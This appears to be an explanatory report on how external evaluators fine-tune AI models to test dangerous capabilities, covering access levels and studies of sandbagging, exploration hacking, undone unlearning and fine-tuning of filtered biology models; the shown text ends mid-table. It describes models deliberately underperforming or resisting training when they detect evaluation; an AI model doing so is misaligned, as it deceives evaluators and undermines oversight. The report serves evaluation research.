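# Independence and access of external evaluators who fine-tune AI models to test for dangerous capabilities

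## Why outsiders would fine-tune a model, and what they need

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some also let outside organisations test them. The developer decides which version of the model these external evaluators see, what they may do to it, how long they have and often what they may publish. One of the strongest ways to check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is to train the model further in the dangerous subject, in a controlled setting, and see how good it gets. OpenAI has done this with one of its own models. It matters whether outsiders can do this too, because an evaluator who can only put questions to a model has to take the developer's word for what further training would have brought out.

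The evaluators differ in who runs them and what they look for. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models for chemical, biological and cyber misuse, among other risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government. METR is a nonprofit that measures how much a model can do without a person steering it. Apollo Research looks for scheming and strategic deception. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on the risks of new biotechnologies and has its own tests of biological skill. Some evaluators are commercial firms, such as Pattern Labs. One developer said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that Pattern Labs had tested its model's skill at evasion, attacking a simulated network and exploiting software flaws.

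### The inability argument

A developer makes an inability argument when it says that a model is safe because the model cannot do the dangerous thing, even when pushed. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, illustrate this with a diamond that is safe from an infant even if the door is unlocked. If the would-be robber is instead an adult in jail, the diamond is safe only as long as the jail holds, and they call an argument of that kind control. An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on other safeguards. Filters fail and users talk models out of their refusals, but this matters little if the model lacks the dangerous capability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, rated inability arguments as simpler and better understood than other arguments that a system will not do harm, and noted that developers at the time largely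 relied on them, openly or not.

The argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous stops working as models improve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, mentions that the company was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology, a level at which a model could give a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. The argument therefore no longer applied to that model in biology. It now matters most for weaker models and for open-weight ones, which anyone can download and train further, because a developer cannot enforce filters on a copy on someone else's computer. For example, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, and concluded that it still did not reach High capability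 in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack.

Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in steps. A red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Testing a model by having it build a weapon would be unsafe, so the team designs proxy tasks, such as questions about weapon development, that the model could do if it were capable of causing the catastrophe. The model fails these tasks, even after someone fine-tunes it to do them. The developer must then argue that fine-tuning would have brought out the skill if the model had it, that the model will not acquire it later, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers.

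Most of the problems arise in the middle of that chain, with elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Under-elicitation means drawing out less than the model can do, which makes its score too low. In their template, Goemans and colleagues make "no under-elicitation" a claim that the developer has to support separately from the test results. This seems right, because a low score alone can't show whether the model lacks the capability or the tester failed to elicit it.

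The way evaluators test a model can greatly change its score, even when the model itself stays the same. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which models had to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found the gains from elicitation comparable to those from five to twenty times more training compute.

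Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that when a model succeeds at a task, the evaluator knows it can do at least that much, but when it fails, the evaluator learns very little. Another method might have worked, and no test can show that the last method tried was the best one. They allow a partial exception where the worry is misuse by people, because evaluators then need only find more of the model's capabilities than an attacker would, not all of them. Fine-tuning can give evaluators that advantage, but not if the attacker can fine-tune too, as with stolen or openly released weights.

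### An invented example

Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it scores at least 70% on a set of virology questions. (These numbers are made up.) With careful prompting the model scores 52%, and the developer declares it safe. That conclusion holds only if further training would add less than 18 points. An evaluator who can prompt the model but not fine-tune it could repeat the test with better prompts and perhaps reach 55%, but could not tell whether training would add the remaining 15 points.

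Refusals may account for some of the gap. Suppose the model declined 12 of every 100 questions and got 52 of the other 88 right, or 59%. If it did equally well on the ones it declined, its score would rise by about 7 points, and the developer's margin would shrink from 18 points to 11 without any additional training on viruses.

Suppose the evaluator then trains the model on virology and tests it again on questions not used in the training. If it scores 74%, the developer's claim is false. If it scores 63%, the claim has passed a serious test, though someone with better data or more computing power might still gain the last 7 points. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the dangerous task. Such a model is far from being able to do the dangerous task itself, so small errors in elicitation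 don't matter.

Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities, which is why the final test needs separate questions. A model trained on the test items may memorise them and look more dangerous than it is. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls using the same items for adjustment and the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The Network, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan, suggests as a rule of thumb using 70–80% of the items for adjustment and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Its other practical advice covers prompts, reasoning effort and sampling settings, which an evaluator can vary without any right to train the model.

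### What fine-tuning does

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training on text. Fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies worked examples, such as a flawed laboratory protocol and an expert's correction, and adjusts the weights to make the expert's answer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the trainer supplies tasks and a way to score them. The model attempts the tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to high scores more likely.

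Specialists have disagreed about whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning makes the better test. Clymer and colleagues called supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for inability arguments. They argued that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model happens to try, so if the model never stumbles on a solution, its failure proves little. A year later, Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss. They briefly tried supervised fine-tuning in the cyber domain and found it minimally effective. Both can be right, since the first argument is about what a failed run proves and the second finding is about what raises the score of a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning. For an outsider, the difference is largely practical. Supervised fine-tuning takes a file of good examples and somewhere to upload it. Wallace and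 colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, and the attacker they set out to imitate had a seven-figure dollar computing budget.

The goal of the training matters as much as the method. Wallace and colleagues distinguish anti-refusal training, which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, from domain-specific training, which tries to make the model better at the harmful work. In anti-refusal training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and brought refusals close to zero while maintaining its performance on general science questions. This training comes first because a test can't measure a model's knowledge if the model refuses to answer. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test for this reason.

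Domain training took more work. For biology, the team collected public and internal datasets, had another model plant errors in laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could learn to find them, and trained gpt-oss to use a web browser. For cyberattack, the team trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player must find a string hidden in a target system. They used high-school and college challenges and some ungraded ones, and kept the professional ones for the final test. An evaluator who only removes refusals learns what the model already knows, but the inability argument also depends on what the model could be taught. The next section describes experiments on how much domain training adds.

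METR's guidelines for elicitation (2024) make a related distinction between "spurious" and "real" failures. Refusals are spurious because a little training removes them, so an evaluator should fix them or count the run as a success. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator should make an honest attempt to train them away on practice tasks, then count any that remain as failures. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation.

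Even a well-run attempt at fine-tuning can miss a capability. The examples may be too few, or may teach a method that does not suit the model when another would, or the optimisation may go wrong. Goemans and colleagues add that a state attacker might have better training data than any evaluator, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. Barnett and Thiergart note that for skills beyond any human's, there may be no examples to train on. Fine-tuning is one of the better defences against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose, because training on correct answers pushes the model towards giving them. But Clymer and colleagues allow that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. A failed fine-tuning run therefore needs careful interpretation, but this is hardly a reason to prefer prompting, which has most of the same weaknesses and fewer of the strengths.

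### Which version of the model

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI lists what it thinks an outside evaluator needs. The list includes both the version of the model the public will get and a helpful-only version, which is made to answer every request. It also includes the ability to switch safeguards on and off, access to fine-tuning through an API (an interface that lets the evaluator's software send instructions to the developer's), and regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers.

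The helpful-only model is the natural starting point for dangerous-capability fine-tuning. An evaluator who gets only the public version can try to train the refusals away, but that takes time, and if done clumsily it may damage the model's abilities, so that the model scores too low even once the refusals are gone. Testing the public version is useful for a different purpose, which is to find out what an ordinary user can get out of the product and whether the safeguards hold. The training interface must also be free of filters. Developers have good reason to screen what ordinary customers upload, but an evaluator can't run the test if the interface rejects hazardous training data. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers about the highest level of access they had granted, it listed a "fine-tuning interface without safety gatekeeping" as a separate answer from a helpful-only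 model.

An early checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) gives evaluators more weeks to work, but training continues after it is saved. If the later stages make the model more capable, a test of the early checkpoint underestimates the released model, and fine-tuning will not reliably make up the difference. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, while acknowledging that how to define "sufficiently similar" is an open scientific question. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint, which they describe as having similar final capabilities to the released model, but they warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with the model card's. A near-final, helpful-only checkpoint is probably the best compromise, if the developer also tells the evaluator what changed afterwards.

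### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to classify evaluators' access. It divides access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access opens up some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and allows fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access is full access to the internals. The paper builds three Access Levels from these, each including everything the previous level allows.

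| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; the model's reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; brief assertions about internal tests; list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning on custom data; control of sampling; output probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Adds a detailed description of internal test methods; settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
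| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the safety filters | Adds full internal reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

An evaluator at AL1 may have exactly the right version of the model and still be unable to run the test, because fine-tuning on custom data only becomes available at AL2. AL3 adds a custom loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the model's output is during training. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this error. With a standard fine-tuning service, the evaluator chooses the examples but the developer chooses the formula. An evaluator who can write the formula can train towards goals that imitating examples does not capture, and can design training to expose behaviour that a model hides. Repeating OpenAI's reinforcement learning from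 outside would require either this control or a reinforcement learning service that the developer had built for the purpose. AL2 may therefore be enough for supervised fine-tuning but not for reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI preferred.

Charnock and colleagues proposed these levels based on published reports, expert discussions and their own reading of what the EU's code of practice means by "appropriate" access. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, instead use four categories. One is "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. This category is useful here because it separates the ability to train a model from possession of it.

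Oddly, the scheme sets the same minimum time for AL1 and AL2, although an evaluator who fine-tunes has to build a dataset, train the model, look at what went wrong and usually train again. Charnock and colleagues themselves observe that evaluators need more time to use deeper access, and that with three weeks or less they usually cannot design new methods or re-run failed tests. Twenty business days may be enough for a team that arrives with its data ready, but it looks short for one that starts from nothing.

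Developers have a serious objection, which is that a successful test produces a model that is better at biology or hacking than the original and does not refuse, plus a dataset that could be used to make another. UK AISI acknowledges that evaluators' work may produce systems riskier than the ones they received. Charnock and colleagues answer that the weights can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through an API, with legal and technical controls on the rest, and they judge AL2 to be "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. These measures protect against theft of the weights better than against leaks of training data and methods, which the evaluator necessarily holds.

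### What an evaluator can report

Under-elicitation can appear in an evaluator's report in quite different forms, and each needs its own evidence.

The evaluator may report that its access limited its own elicitation. In the invented example, it would state that it reached 55% with prompting alone, could not fine-tune, and regards the figure as a minimum. The evaluator can write this without knowing about the developer's work or criticizing it, since the developer may have fine-tuned the model thoroughly in private.

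An evaluator who wants to report that a developer's elicitation was weak needs the developer's records of what data it trained on, how long it trained, and whether the score was still rising when it stopped. Goemans and colleagues want developers to submit this kind of documentation, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. Under METR's guidelines, the reviewer should look for, among other things, an explanation of every failed run and evidence that the testers tried to fix the failures they could. This is a methodology review, and it doesn't require access to the model. OpenAI favours extending it to cases where access or infrastructure makes it impractical for outsiders to run the tests themselves. The case for this is reasonable, since few outsiders could match OpenAI's training system. It also fits the view of the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large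 developers, that outside assessment complements internal testing. However, a reviewer can find that a training run was too short without being able to say whether a longer one would have added 3 points or 20.

Only an evaluator who has worked on the model can report getting a higher score from it than the developer did. If the developer published 52% and the evaluator trained the model to 74%, the claim that the model lacks the capability fails, and showing this doesn't require the developer's records. For a fair comparison, both must use the same questions, the same scoring and the same version of the model or one close to it. Under METR's guidelines, the original testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. This attempt could disprove the declaration, which a methodology review can do only indirectly.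 A failed attempt shows less than a successful one, because the second team may have had poorer data, less computing power or too few days.

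## Experiments on what fine-tuning reveals

An evaluator who trains a real model and sees no improvement can't tell whether the model lacked the capability or the training was poor. Researchers avoid this problem by building models with a known capability. They measure how well a model does a task, so they know what testers should find. Then they train it to do the task badly and see whether testers can restore the original performance. Researchers call models built for study in this way model organisms.

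### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Most of the experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters (weights), and the tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding the mistake in faulty code and answering multiple-choice questions. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password.

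Ordinary prompts brought out only the weaker performance, as intended. On tasks that call for a long answer, supervised fine-tuning on one good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models performed better than Llama 7B but often far below their real ability, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an older Claude. An outside evaluator therefore needs examples from someone good at the task, which in virology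 probably means paying specialists to write them.

The team also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where the tester can recognise a right answer but can't supply one. It recovered most of the locked model's skill in coding and in finding mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a right answer to reinforce.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made password-locked models harder to unlock by combining the password with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is absent, whereas ordinary password-locking trains only the outputs (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). The resulting model resisted prompting on code generation but not fine-tuning (Finke,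 Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026). Hofstätter and colleagues compared methods including putting worked examples in the prompt and training away refusals, and found that those based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

The testers had the weights in both experiments, but the successful method needed only a file of good examples and permission to train the model on them, which is AL2 in the scheme from the previous section. Charnock and colleagues found that developers often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, which would have allowed only the methods that failed.

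Fine-tuning is no longer the only method that works on these models. Hofstätter and colleagues tried and failed to bring out the hidden skill by adding to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a more precise edit, which sets part of the activations to the value they take in an honest reference. Across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this edit closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance. The edit is a useful second check, but it doesn't help an outsider who can't fine-tune, because editing activations usually requires even deeper access.

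### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

No developer would ship a model with a password lock, but developers do try to make models forget hazardous material, a process called unlearning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before unlearning, the model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. Afterward, the best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, about what a model would get by guessing.

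The team then tried to bring the knowledge back. Five kinds of attack used the prompt alone, and the best of them raised scores only to between 27% and 39%. Six others changed the model's weights or activations, and the best of these raised scores to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods. The model from the eighth method reached only 36%, but it had become so bad at writing fluent text that its resistance was worth little.

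The fine-tuning attacks, which were among the most effective, used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps (adjustments of the weights). A model can learn little about a subject from so few examples, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the model. A developer or outside evaluator who tested these models only by prompting would have reported a comfortable margin of safety.

### The auditing game

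The testers in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something, whereas real evaluators don't know this in advance and work to a deadline. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at UK AISI, therefore set up a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged on at least one test and three that were honest. To make the sandbaggers harder to identify, the red team trained them to imitate a weaker model and gave some of the honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team, of three or four people, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

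In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, simple classifiers for detecting signs of deception in a model's activations. It judged one of the five models correctly, but wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed an actual sandbagger.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained each model on one correct answer from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. One of the sandbaggers, Cedar, improved so much that the team identified it with confidence. The other, Oak, sandbagged on only one test, a set of hacking challenges that require tools, and the team ran out of time before setting up training for such tasks. When the researchers did this after the game, training on a single example raised Oak's score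 by about 35 percentage points. The final result was two models out of five.

Fine-tuning looks poor here because the game scored detection, meaning whether the blue team could tell a sandbagger from an honest model. Fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points, which caused false alarms. These would not be errors in an inability argument. If a little training adds 10 points to a model's virology score, the original score was too low, whatever the reason. Fine-tuning on a single example recovered the hidden performance of both sandbaggers. It raised Oak's score by much more than the 13 points gained with the password, so it must have done more than restore what the password unlocked.

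Other kinds of training did not work. Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of their capabilities and lowered most of their scores, and training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had likewise found that training on a subject the lock did not cover did little to unlock the model. An evaluator therefore needs to train on the dangerous subject itself, which requires an unfiltered interface.

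The blue team had more access than most outsiders get. It had the models' weights and activations, a weaker model that it knew to be honest, and up to sixteen correct demonstrations for each test. It still missed Oak because it was short of time.

### When training fails

In 2026 researchers began to build models that resist training as well as prompting. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to this resistance because it learns from the model's own attempts. A common version scores each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same question. If a model gives the same wrong answer eight times, every attempt scores zero, so none beats the average and the training has nothing to strengthen. A model could exploit this by never trying the approach that works. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) taught versions of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to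 do this.

One version always chose the shortest answer to multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and its accuracy stayed flat throughout reinforcement learning. Another version aimed to answer wrongly, and the same training raised its accuracy from 25% (chance) to over 50%. The team then built a more realistic model with a search tool, following the method OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. When a tag in the prompt marked the question as part of an evaluation, this model searched for something vague, such as "biology studies", when it needed the name of a virus. Reinforcement learning made it use the tool more often, but its accuracy on tagged questions fell.

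Supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly undid the resistance. Ten steps of training on examples from a set of 2,560 raised the model's accuracy on tagged biology questions from 80% to 98%, matching a model that had never been locked. In a similar experiment on coding, about 100 steps overcame the resistance of the most strongly locked model, even though the examples came from a smaller model.

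These results bear on how a developer and an outside evaluator might divide the work. There is no sign that gpt-oss was deliberately underperforming, but finding little or no improvement from reinforcement learning like OpenAI's can't rule it out. A short run of supervised fine-tuning is a second check that takes little compute, and an evaluator with AL2 access could carry it out. It requires good examples, which Jang and colleagues concede may not be available in the cases that matter most. They did not test examples from easier tasks.

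Finke and colleagues trained a model to keep withholding a capability during fine-tuning. The original model, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, found 71% of a set of hard-to-spot software flaws. They trained it to report easy flaws and withhold the hard ones. The resulting model reported none of the hard flaws, either when asked directly or after ten rounds of questioning by another AI model. Short fine-tuning had little effect. The model reported 3% of the hard flaws after 64 steps on ordinary chat conversations, and 8% after two steps on a weaker model's attempts at the same task. A password-locked model given the same training reported 31% and 61%, respectively.

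Longer chat training did overcome the resistance, but only at 512 steps, when the model reported 40% of the hard flaws. It was still withholding them at 384 steps, and beyond 512 its answers became incoherent. The training also damaged the skill it was supposed to reveal. The original model, which was not sandbagging, fell from 71% to 32% after only 64 steps. An evaluator who used this method alone would have underestimated the model whether or not it was sandbagging.

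The experiment's limits make the failure less alarming. Finke and colleagues trained their model against several of the methods they later tested it with, and they did not try training it on correct answers from an expert. Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all the hidden performance of simpler sandbagging models with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and Finke and colleagues accept that this might work on their model. Their testers also could not see the model's written reasoning, where it named the hard flaws about as often as the original model did. An evaluator with access to that reasoning, which AL1 includes, could have caught the model without any training.

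### Outside fine-tuning of open-weight models

Outsiders can fine-tune an open-weight model without the developer's permission. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release.

Much of the outside work has been on specialised biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences in roughly the way a language model learns from text. Developers often leave virus data out of the training set, as with the DNA model Evo 2, so that the model will be of little use for designing dangerous viruses. Outsiders can test for themselves whether this precaution still works after fine-tuning.

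*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports a partial recovery of capability after a team led from Johns Hopkins University fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 virus genomes. The team measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next letter of a sequence. Lower is better, and random guessing among DNA's four letters scores 4. Evo 2's median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the viruses used in training, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on twelve viruses it had not seen. The result on unseen viruses was not significantly better than that of a control version trained on viruses that infect bacteria. In a test of predicting which mutations would help an unseen virus escape the immune system, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while a specialist tool scored 0.8. These results may understate how much capability fine-tuning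 can recover, because limited computing power forced the team to shorten the sequences the model could take in.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), from Scale AI, Princeton, SecureBio and other organisations, drew more capability from the same model by fine-tuning it. They measured how well the model's ranking of virus mutations agreed with laboratory results, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fine-tuning raised agreement from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. This is a large relative improvement, but 0.164 is still weak agreement. The run took 28.9 hours on one high-end H100 chip, or about $116 at $4 an hour. In a separate test, the model learned to predict the sequences of close relatives of the training viruses much more easily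 than those of distant ones.

Neither team could compare Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data, because none exists. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from UK AISI, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, solved this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training their own models from scratch. They built protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without virus data, so they could compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size.

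Filtering made the models worse at predicting virus proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The largest model took 12 to 20 hours on an H100 to match its unfiltered counterpart, which cost $47 to $79. At the same hourly rate, doing this for a model about a fifth of that size cost roughly $15. In its summary of 26 October 2026, AISI called filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

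The dollar figures exclude the cost of finding and preparing the data, though most protein data is public. The team trained each model only once, used a single design, and measured prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues note that the cost rises with model size and might become an obstacle for much larger models.

Filtering has been harder to undo in language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from UK AISI, the research group EleutherAI and Oxford removed text on dual-use biology from the training data, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The University of Oxford (2025) described this as training on up to 25,000 scientific papers, and said the resistance was over ten times greater than earlier methods had achieved. Yet Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone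 with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering for less than $100 in computing costs.

Both descriptions can be true because 10,000 steps is a long run for a small model but not an expensive one. In the tests by Che and colleagues, sixteen steps were enough to undo unlearning, but an evaluator who stopped at sixteen here would have concluded that the model could not acquire the capability. An outside reviewer therefore needs to know how long a failed run lasted.

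These outside studies all concern biology. For cyberattacks, the main public example is still OpenAI's own fine-tuning of gpt-oss. UK AISI has measured the hacking skill of open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. This comparison doesn't show how much more skill the models would gain from additional training.

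### When customers cannot fine-tune

A developer that keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning service can object that fine-tuning results are irrelevant to its product, because its customers can only write prompts. By this reasoning, if the model in the invented example scores 52% with good prompting and 74% after training on virology, customers can get only 52%, and reporting 74% makes the product look more dangerous than it is.

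The objection assumes that the developer's testers have already found the best prompts. Che and colleagues checked this by comparing fine-tuning with prompt-based attacks on 65 versions of their model, most of them saved at different stages of unlearning. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based attacks. UK AISI then supplied private prompt-based attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65. A short fine-tuning run can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might extract, including one that nobody has found yet. However, all 65 versions came from the same small model, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

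Sandbagging is a bigger problem for the objection, because a model that underperforms only when tested would give customers its full ability without any fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues built a model that wrote deliberately faulty code whenever a task mentioned Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. It passed about 20% of the checks on those tasks and about 65% on the others, so prompting it under test conditions would have understated what it could do for ordinary customers.

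The developer's promise about access may also not last. Someone who steals the weights can train the model as freely as if it were open. The developer may release the weights later or add a fine-tuning service after the safety tests are over. Che and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten training examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5. Even if the developer never releases the weights, UK AISI's comparison suggests that open-weight models reach similar hacking skill within months, so a closed model's result after fine-tuning is a useful warning of what will soon be available to anyone.

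The remaining part of the objection concerns how much training is relevant. Fine-tuning on a few good examples mostly reveals what the model can already do, which matters for every model, including one that customers can only prompt. Weeks of training on specialist data teach the model new skills that a customer could not get from it by prompting. For a closed product, the first kind of test should count towards the decision to release it, while the second is more relevant to what would happen if the weights leaked. An outside evaluator needs fine-tuning access for both, but the first takes far less time and computing power, so refusing it is hard to justify.

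### Planted and natural limits

Researchers deliberately induced nearly all of the sandbagging in these experiments, and a limit that arises naturally might be easier or harder to overcome. Greenblatt and colleagues suspected that their locks were too easy to remove. When given the password, each locked model imitated a version of itself that the team had trained specifically to do well at the task, which probably made the hidden skill easier to bring out than a natural one would be. In a small experiment, models that had learned the lock during their original training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that had learned it afterwards. The number of examples was still small, but this suggests that one may not be enough for a real model.

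Taylor and colleagues give the same warning about their own success in fine-tuning with a single example. Both of their sandbagging models came from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and neither had a motive for underperforming. A model that reasoned about its situation might reveal the sandbagging in that reasoning, or might adapt to the training and resist it. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason about holding back during training when they have enough information about the training, but were much less inclined to actually do so. There is therefore still no evidence of how well fine-tuning works on a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

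The tasks are also unrepresentative. Most had clear right answers, and the testers could get correct examples from a stronger model or an answer key. An evaluator testing for a skill beyond any available expert or model would have neither a stronger model nor an answer key.

Finally, researchers who plant a limit in a model can check how well it performs without that limit. Greenblatt and colleagues could enter the password to see how much skill their training had missed, and Maiwald and colleagues could compare their model with its unfiltered counterpart. An evaluator whose fine-tuning raises a new frontier model's score from 52% to 63% has nothing to compare the 63% with. The experiments make it likely that prompting alone would have missed something, but they don't show how much the fine-tuning missed.

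## What published test reports show about access, model versions and time

The experiments on planted limits suggest that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model will often find abilities that prompting misses. Records of how often outsiders get to fine-tune the leading closed models are patchy. They consist of system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside new models), evaluators' own reports and developers' answers to surveys.

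All of this evidence is observational. We can learn from a report what access a developer gave and what the evaluator found with it, but not what the same evaluator would have found with deeper access, because it tested only with the access it was given.

### Eleven evaluations from 2023 to 2026

The most direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from the surveys behind the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute asks each developer for the highest level of access that any outside evaluator had before release. The options range from the public interface to direct access to the weights, with an unfiltered fine-tuning interface ranked just above a helpful-only model. A developer that answers "helpful-only" is therefore reporting that no outside evaluator had unfiltered fine-tuning access. That answer is better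 evidence than no statement at all, but it relies on the developer's word and doesn't rule out fine-tuning through a filtered interface.

The table below combines these answers with the reports discussed in the rest of this section and with answers to an earlier Future of Life Institute survey, from July 2025. The surveys record the longest continuous access that any one evaluator had, in bands of weeks, which the table converts to working days. Other evaluators of the same model may have had less.

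| Model | Outside evaluators | Version tested | Free fine-tuning | Longest access (working days) | Information and other access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | ARC Evals | Early and release versions | No | Not stated | Not stated |
| o3 (2025) | US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; helpful-only for some | No | 11–15 | Early version of the safeguards, for UK AISI |
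| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not named | Preview version with safety filters off | No | 16–25 | Not stated |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not named | Helpful-only | No | More than 25 | Not stated |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, CAISI, UK AISI and others | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; helpful-only for some | No | 11–15 | Some internal test results; written reasoning for some |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated | 5 or fewer | Not stated |
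| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | No | 11–15 | Not stated |
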